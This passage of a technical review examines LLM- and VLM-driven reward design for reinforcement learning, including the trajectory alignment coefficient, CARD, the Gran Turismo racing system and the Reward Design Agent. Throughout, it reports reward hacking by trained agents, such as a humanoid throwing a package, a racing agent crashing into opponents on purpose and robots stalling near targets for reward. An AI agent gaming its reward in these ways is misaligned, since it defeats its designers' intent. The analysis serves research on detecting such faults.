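| Fight a spider | 53% | 85% | 99% |
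| Milk a cow | 50% | 95% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 47% | 70% | 67% |
| Hunt a cow | 29% | 52% | 58% |

These figures are averages over three training runs, using the best saved version of each agent. The standard errors for RL-VLM-F are between 22 and 38 percentage points, so the size of its disadvantage is uncertain.

Chen and colleagues asked the VLM about single images because they consider its reasoning about video less reliable in complex scenes. *CoRe* (2026) has the VLM compare videos instead, on the grounds that one frame may not contain enough information to express a preference. It also gives the VLM images of the start and the goal, and leaves out pairs that the VLM labels incomparable. Video is better when the instruction specifies how to do the task, because a package at its destination looks the same in a still image whether the robot pushed it there or threw it.

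## Testing reward code on recorded behaviour

A designer can test reward code without training anything by running it on stored rollouts and checking whether those that fit the instruction better get higher total rewards. Most reward code reads positions, speeds and contacts, so the recordings need to include these as well as video.

A person or a VLM also has to decide which rollouts are better. The VLM does this by comparing them in pairs, as in the previous section.

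### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how well a reward function agrees with such labels. They call their measure the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. When there are no ties, it is

(2P − N) / N,

where N is the number of labelled pairs and P is the number in which the preferred rollout gets the higher reward. With ten labelled pairs and agreement on seven, the coefficient is (2 × 7 − 10)/10 = 0.4. A coefficient of 1 means agreement on every pair, and −1 means disagreement on every pair. At 0, the reward agrees with half the labels, which is no better than tossing a coin.

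Ten pairs are weak evidence, since a coin would agree with at least seven of ten labels about 17% of the time.

The full formula, which comes from a 1945 statistic called Kendall's tau-b, allows for ties:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

Here Q is the number of pairs on which the reward and the label disagree, X is the number tied only in the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the labels. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Four of the ten pairs compare a success with a failure, and six compare a near miss with a hopeless attempt. The reward agrees with the label on four pairs and ties on six, so the coefficient is 4/√(10 × 4), or about 0.63. The reward function never orders a pair wrongly, but it gives an agent no credit for getting closer to success.

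The coefficient can also compare policies by their average reward. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a self-driving car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather leave the car parked. The reward orders the other five pairs of policies correctly, so the coefficient is 0.67. Even with only one pair wrong, training on this reward could produce a car that crashes on 10% of its trips.

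The rollouts in a pair should start from the same situation, so that potential-based shaping, described in the first section, shifts both totals by the same amount and leaves the coefficient unchanged. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping can reverse the ranking of a pair if the starting situations differ, even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

### Does the coefficient help people choose?

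Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning. The task was a small grid world with food and water in the corners. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants watched 12 rollouts ranked from best to worst, then chose between two reward functions at a time. Each person worked under all three conditions:

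| What participants saw | Chose the better reward function | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, coefficient and a chart of the two rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The researchers trained agents on both reward functions and counted the one that produced better agents as the better function. When participants saw only the reward functions, 55% of them did no better than chance. Participants took about half as long with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times excluded the time needed to rank the rollouts.

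The conditions were favourable because the labels contained no mistakes and the faults were large. The ranking came from the same measure of hunger that the researchers later used to score the agents. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, agents trained on the worse one averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, while those trained on the better one averaged about 30 to 52.

In a follow-up with a harder task, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The human labels came from one of the researchers, who had watched 148 pairs of clips and chosen the better landing in each. All participants could see the total rewards their weights gave to the clips, and six also saw the coefficient.

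Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. Success rates varied widely between people. The control group's mean and standard error were both 0.20, which for five people implies that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. Agents trained on the simulator's own reward function succeeded in every run, so the coefficient helped people but did not make them as good as the original designers.

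### Filtering generated code

When a model writes the reward functions, the coefficient can be used to choose which ones to train agents on. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* describes a system that generates many reward functions and trains agents only on those with the highest coefficients. The system can't filter reward functions in the first round, because the labels are a VLM's comparisons of agents from earlier rounds.

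Other systems avoid comparing pairs by using recordings whose quality is already known. *Code as Reward* (Venuto, Islam and colleagues, 2024) uses expert runs and random ones. It gives GPT-4 pictures of the start and end of a task. GPT-4 divides the task into steps and, for each step, writes a program that checks from an image whether the step is complete. The agent earns a reward for completing a step.

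Their verifier runs each program on 2 expert rollouts and 100 random ones. The program must report the step as complete in both expert rollouts and in fewer than 10% of the random ones. If it fails either test, GPT-4 has to revise it.

In one grid world, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. GPT-4's first test for fetching the key was whether the agent had come close to it. Agents moving at random did so in 43% of rollouts, so the verifier rejected the program. The version that passed checks whether the key has disappeared from the image. Across all the tasks, GPT-4 wrote between two and six failed versions of each completion test before one passed.

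An agent given the extra rewards solved a large version of the key task, which an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal could not. This comparison measures the value of rewarding intermediate steps but doesn't test whether the verifier helped.

Venuto and colleagues also describe a fault that their verifier would miss. If the task is to put several red blocks into bowls, a program that recognises only one of the blocks would report success too early. Experts put that block into a bowl and random agents rarely do, so the program passes. Venuto and colleagues suggest also requiring the program to report success only near the end of an expert rollout. This check would still miss the fault if the expert moves the recognised block last.

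### Skipping training runs

CARD, a system by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, compares successful rollouts with failed ones. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes a reward function, and CARD trains an agent on it and stores 100 rollouts.
2. GPT-4 revises the reward function based on a report from training.
3. CARD runs the new code on the stored rollouts and checks how often successes earn a higher average reward per step than failures.
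4. If the share is above 80%, CARD trains a new agent. Otherwise it skips training and sends GPT-4 an example of a success and a failure, with their rewards.

Each skipped training run saved between half an hour and about four hours on one graphics card, depending on the task. CARD used about 14,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) per task, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka, mostly because it queried GPT-4 three times instead of 96. CARD's rewards were about as good as those of human experts, or better, on 10 of 12 robot tasks.

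CARD compares average reward per step because a run usually ends on success, which gives failed runs more time to collect reward. But the agent is trained to maximise total reward, so using averages can hide a fault in the reward function. Suppose a robot that reaches the target earns 1 per step for 20 steps, while one that stalls near it earns 0.5 per step for 100 steps. The reward function passes CARD's test because the successful run has the higher average, but training favours stalling because it earns 50 in total rather than 20.

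*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* also uses averages, which are easier to justify there because its clips differ in length and racing is closer to a continuous activity.

### When the labels are wrong

Random labelling mistakes do limited harm. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random, the expected coefficient is the true one multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 20% of labels wrong, a perfect reward function would score 0.6 on average but still tend to score higher than a worse one. Muslimani and colleagues prove a related result for a version of the coefficient used to train a reward model directly. Under certain conditions, the best reward model stays the same as long as every label is more likely to be right than wrong.

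Consistent mistakes do not average out in this way. For example, the benchmark test counted the humanoid's thrown package as a success. A check like CARD's, which takes its labels from such a test, would penalize a reward function for scoring a throw lower than a genuine but failed push.

A published log from Sun and colleagues also suggests a faulty recording. The task was to lift a cube, and the reward averaged −1.64 per step for a successful rollout and −0.17 for a failed one. GPT-4 then halved the penalties for distance and large movements and multiplied the reward for lifting by five. The averages became −0.82 and −0.08, so the failed rollout still scored higher.

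The successful rollout's total went from −170.08 to −85.04, exactly half at the printed precision. GPT-4 had halved the penalty weights, raised the weight on lifting and left the weight on grasping unchanged, so the total could halve exactly only if the robot had earned nothing for lifting or grasping. If the printed code is the code that ran, either the rollout was not a real success or the software read the wrong data when replaying it. GPT-4 accepted the "success" label and kept adjusting the weights, although changing the weight on lifting cannot help a rollout that earns nothing for it.

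The rejected code appears elsewhere in the paper as CARD's finished reward for this task. CARD did about as well as the other automated methods, or better, on every task, so the check may have rejected a usable reward function.

### A set of recordings without throws

Even with perfect labels, the check covers only behaviour that someone has recorded. The box-pushing reward from the section on reading code gives 1 for each step with the box at the target and 0.2 for each step with both hands on the box. Here it is applied to five invented rollouts of 100 steps, listed from best to worst:

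| Rollout | Steps of contact | Box arrives | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick push | 50 | Step 60 | 50 |
| Slow push | 70 | Step 80 | 34 |
| Push that stops short | 40 | Never | 8 |
| Brief touch | 10 | Never | 2 |
| No contact | 0 | Never | 0 |

The reward orders all ten pairs correctly, so the coefficient is 1. The corrected version, which counts arrival only if the hands stayed on the box while it moved, gives the same five totals, so the recordings provide no reason to choose one version over the other.

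A sixth rollout, a throw, earns 80.4 under the original reward. If the labeller ranks it below the three pushes but above the other two rollouts, the original reward orders 12 of the 15 pairs as the labeller does, and its coefficient falls to 0.6. Under the corrected reward, the throw earns only 0.4. That reward orders 14 pairs correctly and has a coefficient of 0.87.

A larger set of recordings can make the problem harder to see. If the original reward ranked 20 ordinary rollouts correctly and the set also included one throw, the reward would score at least 0.81, even if the labeller ranked the throw last. The designer should therefore also check which rollout earns the most reward, since training pushes the agent towards the highest total.

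Muslimani and colleagues recommend using recordings of varied behaviour, such as those from agents partly trained on different reward functions. In their grid world, coefficients from 12 rollouts had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200, and using 25 rollouts raised this to 0.93. Fully ranking 12 rollouts gives 66 pairs, while the Gran Turismo system needed about 100 labelled pairs for a reliable filter. However, coefficients from a small sample can closely match those from a large one when both samples lack the same exploit.

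*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* cites research showing that a reward can track the designer's goal closely on ordinary behaviour but stop tracking it once an agent optimises the reward. A designer who suspects an exploit can script it in the simulator and add the recording to the set. The Gran Turismo system adds labelled rollouts from its newly trained agents after every round, so a trick one agent discovers can help filter out reward functions in the next round that reward it.

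## Choosing between reward functions by watching the trained agents

No set of recordings contains every trick, so a designer eventually has to train agents on the remaining reward functions and watch what they do. A trusted fitness metric makes it easy to pick the best agent, but motor racing has no such metric for fair driving. The rules are imprecise, and experienced stewards apply them by watching replays. Sony AI ran into this problem with a handwritten reward for its racing agent, GT Sophy. The company's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) recounts that a week before the agent's first exhibition race in 2021, internal tests found it crashing into opponents on purpose. The game developer's testers warned that this would get it disqualified, and the team had to change the reward and train new agents within the week.

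In earlier systems, people watched the trained agents. *REvolve* (2024) asks people to compare pairs of videos and converts their choices into Elo ratings, which replace the fitness metric. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write six reward functions per round and asks a person to pick the best and worst of the six resulting agents.

One task was to make a humanoid jump like a real human. The most common result was a humanoid that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which would pass a test that measured only height off the ground. In the first round, a volunteer chose a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs over this one, even though it never left the ground. By the fifth round, the humanoid bent both legs to jump. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred the final agent to the best agent trained with reward functions written without feedback.

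This takes a lot of a person's time. Yu and colleagues count 49 comparisons over five rounds, and participants wait several hours between rounds while new agents train. Yu and colleagues also left out a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because people couldn't tell from video whether it was obeying.

### One run of the Gran Turismo system

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* gives the comparisons to a VLM. Its main instruction is deliberately vague: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". GPT-4o writes the reward functions and GPT-4.1 judges the agents. A run has four rounds, each with the following steps:

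1. GPT-4o writes ten reward functions. Each is a weighted sum of simple components, such as a reward for progress along the track and a penalty for collisions. GPT-4o also chooses the weights.
2. A filter keeps the five reward functions with the highest trajectory alignment coefficients, based on preference labels from earlier rounds.
3. The system trains one agent on each of the five.
4. GPT-4.1 compares all ten possible pairs of agents.
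5. A Bradley-Terry model turns the ten preferences into a ranking, and a person watches the top agent and comments on its driving.
6. The winning reward function goes into the next prompt, along with the comments and the values of its components during training.

Since the judge compares every pair once, the top agent is the one that wins the most of its four comparisons.

Training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one graphics card and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The agents in the search get about a fifth as much training, and also learn from driving experience saved from the previous round's winner. The judge therefore compares partly trained agents, and the reward function it picks may not produce the best agent after full training. After the fourth round, the researchers train new agents on the winning reward function for the full length.

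### What the judge saw

A four-lap race lasts 10 to 30 minutes, but the judge receives only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever is shorter, at ten frames per second. The system cuts this into 15-second clips and gives GPT-4.1 a clip of each agent at the same time, together with the game's data for every frame, to describe and compare. A language model then reads the descriptions of all the clips and picks the better agent. The researchers found it important to show the clips together, since a small error in a description matters less if the comparison is still correct.

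Because the judge sees at most three minutes, it would miss a collision in the third lap. It also cannot declare a tie, and the study does not mention repeating comparisons with the agents in the opposite order. If the judge tends to favour the agent it sees first, the ranking can be biased. By contrast, the VLM in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generation, compares each pair of images in both orders and can declare a tie.

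To test the judge, the researchers took ten rounds at random from their runs, which gave 100 pairs of agents. Ten people who knew the game each labelled 20 to 30 pairs from video, with at least two people labelling each pair. The researchers then measured how often the VLM's preferences matched the human labels when it had different information:

| Who made the comparison | Information | Agreement with human experts |
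|---|---|---|
| Other human experts | Video | 78.54% |
| VLM | Video and state data | 74.14% |
| VLM | State data only | 71.48% |
| VLM | Video only | 62.96% |

With state data alone, the judge scored 21 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. Adding video raised its score by less than 3 points, which could easily be due to chance with only 100 pairs. Most of the judge's ability therefore came from reading the state data, a log of numbers. The experts saw only the video, so it must have contained useful information that GPT-4.1 missed.

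The study treats the agreement between humans as an upper limit for the VLM, but a perfect judge could exceed it. Suppose every pair has a correct answer and each expert finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.785,

which gives q ≈ 0.88. A judge that was always right would then agree with an expert 88% of the time. On the same assumptions, the VLM was right on about 82% of pairs with both kinds of information, 78% with state data and 67% with video. These figures are only rough, because people's mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent.

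State data works well for racing because a log can record who is ahead, when cars touch and when a tyre leaves the track. But the reward code also reads the game's state, so a wrong variable or a misleading description of one could affect both the reward and the judge's verdict.

Other instructions ask for movements that are harder to judge from a log. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots to perform particular movements, such as a four-legged trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together. Three VLMs, all newer than GPT-4.1, rated the results from 1 to 5 using videos from three angles and some facts from the simulator. A separate program scored the trot from the simulator's state, combining leg coordination with speed, smoothness and whether the robot stayed up.

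The VLMs gave an average rating of 4.67 to a robot that scored 86.8% on the program's measure, 4.61 to one that scored 9.8%, and 3.94 to one that scored 0%. The program multiplies its measures together, so its low scores may partly reflect the wrong speed. Even so, Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that VLM ratings alone cannot establish that a robot is coordinating its legs correctly.

ROOT also selects a final agent without a fitness metric, but it compares written descriptions of the agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes these from video during the search, one agent at a time. This takes fewer calls than comparing every pair of videos, but two agents may seem equally good if their descriptions leave out the difference between them.

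### How well the final agents raced

The Gran Turismo researchers entered each final agent in 100 races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers, starting from last place. Since they had no direct measure of sportsmanship, they recorded how long the agent spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the track. They trained five GT Sophy agents and set the limit for each measure at the highest value any of the five reached. An agent that exceeded either limit counted as finishing last.

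Before calculating the results, the researchers kept only the middle half of each agent's races by performance. This reduces the effect of luck, but it can hide rare failures. An agent that drives cleanly in 90 races and causes a pile-up in the other 10 might still pass.

They ran three versions of the system, with ten seeds each:

| Version | Agents within the limits | Agents with a better average place than GT Sophy | Best agent's average distance behind the leader |
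|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards written and five trained per round, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward written and trained per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Ten rewards written and five trained per round, with a language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |

GT Sophy averaged 318 m behind the leader, and a human player who regularly ranks in the top 5% worldwide averaged 549 m.

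The first and third versions used the same filter and let the VLM choose the winner. They differed only in who wrote the comments, so the drop from ten agents to three measures the value of the human comments. If it made no difference who wrote the comments, a gap this large would appear in only about 0.3% of such experiments.

A comparison between agents can't replace those comments because it has no absolute standard. Suppose the limit on contact with other cars is 3 seconds and the five agents in a round spend 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12 seconds in contact. The judge may correctly pick the agent with 6 seconds, but the generator can't tell from that choice that this agent also breaks the limit. Bradley-Terry scores also lack an absolute standard, since adding the same amount to all five scores leaves every prediction unchanged. A person watching the winner can write that it still hits other cars.

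The human comments all came from one of the researchers, who knew what the system needed. The language model was prompted to summarise the agent's driving from the clip descriptions without giving opinions on whether any behaviour was good or bad. GPT-4o therefore received criticism in one version and a neutral summary in the other, so the comparison does not show that a model cannot write useful comments. Letting the language model criticise the driving would have been a fairer test.

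The second version had human comments but no VLM judge, so comparing it with the first tests what the VLM's choices added. It is a reasonable control because, as the researchers point out, picking one of five trained agents at random would be roughly equivalent to training only one. But if the VLM's choices had no effect, a difference at least as large as 10 against 8 would still occur about 47% of the time. The other two columns also favour the first version, though one counts only a few agents and the other describes only the best agent from each version. The agreement test is therefore stronger evidence than the race results that the VLM can choose well. The researchers could have tested whether a person would have chosen better by adding a version in which a human picked from the same five agents.

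They also tried two instructions for unusual driving, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. Human viewers judged that one run of the system was enough for each, and Ma, Seno and colleagues (2025) have published videos of the results. The researchers did not compare the system with other methods on these tasks, and they don't claim that the driving is optimal.

Sony AI later described the work as a sign that reward design can be automated in structured settings where people can state the objective in words. The race results support a narrower claim, because the system reliably met the limits only when a person commented in each round. That person had to comment on only one agent per round, though, while the VLM made all ten comparisons.

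### A filter with too few labels

To test the filter, the researchers pooled the 400 VLM preferences from the ten runs of the full system. They calculated each reward function's coefficient from random samples of these preferences, then checked whether the function with the higher coefficient had produced the agent that the VLM preferred. The filter's predictions were clearly better than guessing only when the samples reached about 100 preferences.

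One run produces ten labels per round, so the filter had ten labels before the second round and only 30 before the fourth. The researchers conclude that the filter probably contributed little to their results. Even the figure of 100 may be optimistic, because the samples came from the same 400 preferences that the filter had to predict, and some labels probably involved the agents being compared. In normal use, the filter assesses new reward functions that have no agents yet.

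The researchers suggest training more agents per round, running more rounds or starting with an existing set of labels. Training n agents gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so nine agents per round would produce 108 labels by the fourth round. But if the system trains agents on nine of every ten reward functions, it has almost none left to filter out. Reusing labels from earlier runs seems more practical, provided the instruction is the same.

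### Mostly a choice of weights

The reward functions that the judge was indirectly choosing between were very similar. All 200 that the researchers analysed had terms for collisions, leaving the track and making progress, and 91% had a term for smooth driving. The researchers ran them on a varied set of recordings and adjusted each function's weights so that its rewards correlated as closely as possible with those from the best generated reward function. After this, the average correlation was nearly 1, so the functions were almost identical apart from their weights.

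The judge's choice of agent was therefore mostly a choice of how to balance the same few aims, such as overtaking and avoiding contact. This is still useful, because first-draft weights are often poor. But selection cannot add a term that none of the candidates contains. GT Sophy's handwritten reward includes a penalty based on an estimate of which car caused a collision. The study's list of the ten most common types of generated term has no separate entry for blame. If every candidate penalises contact regardless of fault, the judge can only choose how strongly to discourage it.

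The generated rewards were less similar to GT Sophy's reward, even after the researchers tuned the weights to match it. Similarity to GT Sophy's reward correlated only weakly with an agent's finishing place (−0.18), so comparing the generated code with a good handwritten reward would have been a poor substitute for watching the agents.

The researchers also tuned the weights of the final reward functions from two weak runs to match the best generated reward, then trained new agents. One run improved. In the other, the agents finished in better places but had more collisions, even though the tuned reward correlated almost perfectly with its target. This is probably because collisions take up very little of a recording, so two reward functions can agree on nearly every step of ordinary driving and still differ in how much they penalise a crash.

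## Using the judge's diagnosis to rewrite the reward

In the Gran Turismo system, a person told the generator what the winning agent still did wrong. In Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent (RDA), a VLM judge does this. It reports which part of the instruction an agent failed to follow and what the agent did instead, and the generator edits the reward code accordingly.

### From subtasks to a diagnosis

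RDA uses GPT-5 for every job in the loop, so the same model writes the rewards and judges the agents. A search goes as follows:

1. GPT-5 reads the instruction and the environment's code, looks at an image of the scene, and splits the task into subtasks. The prompt suggests about five for a simple task and ten for a long one.
2. It writes four reward functions for a robot-arm task or eight for a humanoid task. Each is a weighted sum of components that correspond to the subtasks and range from 0 to 1.
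3. The system trains an agent on each reward function and records three rollouts per agent.
4. GPT-5 scores every rollout on each subtask, with 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success and 0 for failure. It also describes the behaviour and explains the score. After a failed subtask, the later ones score 0 too unless there is clear evidence that the agent managed them.
5. The system averages the scores and collects the explanations into a summary of recurring failures. The reward function with the highest average wins the round.
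6. GPT-5 may reword one subtask, the one that contributed most to the unwanted behaviour.
7. It writes new versions of the winning reward function, and the prompt asks for one modification that deals with the main failures.

Steps 3 to 7 repeat for five rounds. For one humanoid task, that means training 40 agents and judging 120 rollouts. Lee and colleagues estimate that this takes 240 to 360 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 graphics cards.

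Averaging the subtask scores can hide the difference between a small fault and a serious one. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a humanoid pushes a package with its torso, and its seven scores average 0.64. A humanoid that throws the package could get the same average. It might earn 1 each for standing, walking over, lining up and getting the package to the target, 0.5 for touching it with both hands, and 0 for the two subtasks about pushing. RDA picks the winner by the average alone, even though the written criticism of the two agents would differ.

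Rewording a subtask also changes the scoring standard between rounds. Suppose a reward function scores 0.80 in the first round, GPT-5 then makes a subtask stricter, and a better reward function scores 0.75 in the third round. RDA returns the highest-scoring reward function from any round, and Lee and colleagues do not mention rescoring old rollouts against the new subtask list, so RDA could return the worse one.

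### The humanoid that leaned on the package

The package task comes from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot. It has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own. In the full version, the humanoid must walk to the box, put both hands behind it with firm contact, and push it smoothly to the target without losing its balance. A shorter version in the main text requires only that the robot "maintain contact", which a robot pushing with its torso arguably does.

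Eureka's humanoid threw the package. In RDA's published example, the humanoid crouched, leaned its upper body against the box and pushed it along. The third subtask was to place both hands firmly on the box's rear face. The judge scored this subtask 0.5 and reported weak, uneven hand contact, citing a contact reward of 0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40.

GPT-5 concluded that the rewards for moving the box outweighed the reward for touching it. It reworded the subtask to require both palms flat on the rear face throughout the push, then revised the code. Each hand already had a contact score between 0 and 1, and the old contact reward was the average of the two. The revision adds

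b = min(c_left, c_right),

where c_left and c_right are the two contact scores, and multiplies the rewards for forward motion and for progress towards the target by b. If one hand scores 0.8 and the other 0, the average is 0.4 but b is 0, so the robot gets neither reward. This is the same kind of repair as in the box example from the section on reading code.

Early in the search, RDA's agents already delivered the package every time, but their alignment score was only 0.30, close to Eureka's final score of 0.28. RDA's score rose to 0.68 by the end of its search, so its advantage on this task came from the later rounds. On the scale that Lee and colleagues used, 0.68 is still only between "partially correct" and "mostly correct".

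### Closeness in place of contact

The diagnosis was sensible, but the new code only approximates it. The variables available to the generator include the positions of the hands but no contact sensor, so the code estimates contact from distance. The score for each hand is

c = a × e^(−5d),

where d is the distance in metres from the hand to the centre of the box's rear face, and a is a factor close to 1 when the hand is behind the box.

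A palm flat on the rear face, 15 centimetres to one side of the centre, scores about 0.46. A hand held 10 centimetres behind the centre scores about 0.60 without touching anything. The formula can therefore give a higher reward to a robot that leans its torso on the box with its hands hovering nearby than to one that pushes properly with its palms 30 centimetres apart. A judge might notice the hovering hands by watching the next agents, but it could catch the problem before any training by reading the formula.

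The first draft that Lee and colleagues print for this task has faults that a reader could also catch. One term is meant to keep the robot upright by comparing the height of its pelvis with 1.65 metres, which the code calls the robot's standing height. That height would suit the head much better than the pelvis. If the standing robot's pelvis is about 1 metre from the ground, the term equals e^(−(0.65/0.2)²), or about 0.00003, so standing straight earns almost nothing from it.

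The draft also rewards the robot more for waiting near the target than for finishing. A run ends with a bonus of 8 when the package comes within 0.1 metres of the target. A robot that holds the package just outside that limit can earn roughly 0.6 per step from the other terms. At the discount factor of 0.98 that Lee and colleagues used for humanoid tasks, those steps add up to as much as 0.6/(1 − 0.98) = 30.

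In the judged run, the humanoid crouched, and the package stayed close to the target from step 312 until time ran out at step 499. The judge identified both problems but attributed the second to imprecise placement. The component names in the run's log differ from those in the printed draft, so this agent may have trained on different code. Even so, the draft would encourage this behavior. Agents from the full search delivered the package, so if their rewards had this fault, it did not prevent delivery.

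In another printed example, the revision doesn't match the diagnosis. A robot arm had to plug a charger into a socket to within 5 millimetres, but it held the charger in front of the socket until the run ended. The judge attributed this to the reward for closeness, which had levelled off at about 0.72 and left little incentive, other than a success bonus, to push the charger further.

The generator's notes give a different explanation, that a closeness reward of e^(−200d) is too steep to guide the arm from a distance, and replace it with e^(−20d). But under the steeper formula, a value of 0.72 would mean the charger was 1.6 millimetres from its goal, close enough to pass the distance test. Under the gentler one, it would mean 16 millimetres, which better matches the judge's description.

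The judged reward therefore probably used the gentler formula already. Either the example combines pieces from different candidates, or the generator fixed a fault that this reward didn't have. The revised code does include a factor that suits the judge's diagnosis, e^(−100d), which rises from 0.37 at 1 centimetre to 1 at the goal and so rewards the arm for continuing to push.

### Results on 16 tasks

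Lee and colleagues compared RDA with their own version of Eureka, which used the same model, instructions and amount of computation. The tests covered the four HumanoidBench tasks and 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm from ManiSkill, another simulated benchmark. Lee and colleagues give these results, averaged over three training seeds:

| Task | Alignment, RDA | Alignment, Eureka | Success, RDA | Success, Eureka |
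|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill, 12 tasks | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| HumanoidBench, 4 tasks | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| – Push an object | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| – Deliver the package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| – Open a door and leave | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| – Basketball | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

On ManiSkill, RDA's lead in alignment comes entirely from two tasks, plugging in a charger and standing a peg upright. RDA's agents succeeded with the charger in 67% of runs, while Eureka's never did. Eureka's agents passed the success test for standing the peg upright every time, but their alignment score was only 0.46, so they may again have reached the right result in the wrong way. Eureka did better at inserting a peg into a hole, with an alignment score of 0.88 against RDA's 0.50.

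The benchmarks' handwritten rewards did worse than both systems, especially on HumanoidBench, where their average alignment score was 0.16. That comparison is harsh on the reward designers, who wrote the rewards before Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions.

In the basketball task, RDA's agents never scored a basket but got a perfect alignment score, although the top mark is meant for videos in which the agent achieves every goal. GPT-4.1, which gave the alignment scores, therefore seems to have given full marks to agents that did not complete the task. Lee and colleagues explain elsewhere that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the agents from learning to throw it. Without basketball, the averages on HumanoidBench are 0.60 for RDA and 0.46 for Eureka, so the gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

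The charger task has a milder version of the same problem. RDA's alignment score was 1.00, though a third of its runs failed. A gap of a few millimetres may be too small for GPT-4.1 to detect.

### Diagnosis or selection?

To find out which parts of RDA matter, Lee and colleagues started with Eureka and added one part at a time. They used only the charger and package tasks:

| Version | Alignment | Success |
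|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Plus starting each round from the previous best agent | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Plus analysis of rollouts | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Plus subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Nearly all of the improvement in alignment came with the analysis of rollouts. In RDA, this analysis both gives the generator feedback on what to fix and provides the scores used to select the reward function. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

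A second experiment varied how many reward functions RDA writes per round, which gives some idea of how much the judge's criticism and the choice between candidates each contribute. With only one candidate, the judge has no choice to make within a round, so any gain should come mostly from its criticism. The alignment score was 0.46, better than Eureka's 0.31 with several candidates per round, but success fell to 0.20. Alignment then rose to 0.58 with two candidates, 0.74 with four and 0.84 with eight. Criticism seems to help on its own, but much of the improvement depends on having several candidates to choose from.

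The value of subtasks is less certain than the table suggests. Lee and colleagues say subtasks raised the success rate from 0.83 to 1.00 because separate rewards for each step make it easier to learn which actions helped. But their results for individual tasks give the full system a success rate of 0.67 on the charger and 1.00 on the package, an average of 0.84. If those figures are right, subtasks made almost no difference to success.

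### The models that did the scoring

GPT-5 judged agents during the search, but Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the alignment scores they report, to reduce possible bias between generator and evaluator. GPT-4.1 saw five videos per agent and rated each one four times on a scale from 1 to 5. It received only the video and the instruction, so it couldn't use the reward's values as evidence of good behaviour.

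GPT-5's prompt contained 20 images per query, the reward code and the logged value of every component. The instructions were to describe the behaviour from the images and then "classify success using reward values". Logged values can reveal events that happen between images, but they come from the reward being checked, so an error in the reward can cause an error in the verdict.

The package example shows how this might happen. Late in the run, the contact reward was between 0.44 and 0.53, which the judge took as a sign of weak contact because the values never came near 1. The formula in the revised code would give a score of 0.46 to two palms flat on the box 30 centimetres apart. If the judged reward used the same formula, those values were compatible with firm contact. The judge was probably still right, since it also described the robot leaning on the box, but the numbers it cited were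 poor evidence.

Neither the preprint nor the version in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* reports any human ratings to compare with GPT-4.1's. A caption in the journal version uses the phrase "human-coded evaluation", but this refers to the benchmarks' programmed success tests. The lead of 0.70 over 0.47 is therefore based only on GPT-4.1's ratings, and rating each video four times reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

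Lee and colleagues also report scores that don't match their description of how they calculated them. They say they averaged 60 ratings per task and divided by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, but they report scores as low as 0. Rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 would explain this. But all 64 scores for individual tasks and methods are multiples of 1/24, to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely if each were an average of 60 five-point ratings. Six rescaled ratings per task would produce this pattern, as would 24 yes-or-no verdicts. The scores may therefore rest on much less evidence than Lee and colleagues describe.

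A small human study would settle the most important question. Three seeds with five videos each give 15 videos of the package task per system, or 30 for RDA and Eureka together. A few people could rate them all in an afternoon without knowing which system produced each video.

### Other loops that use video

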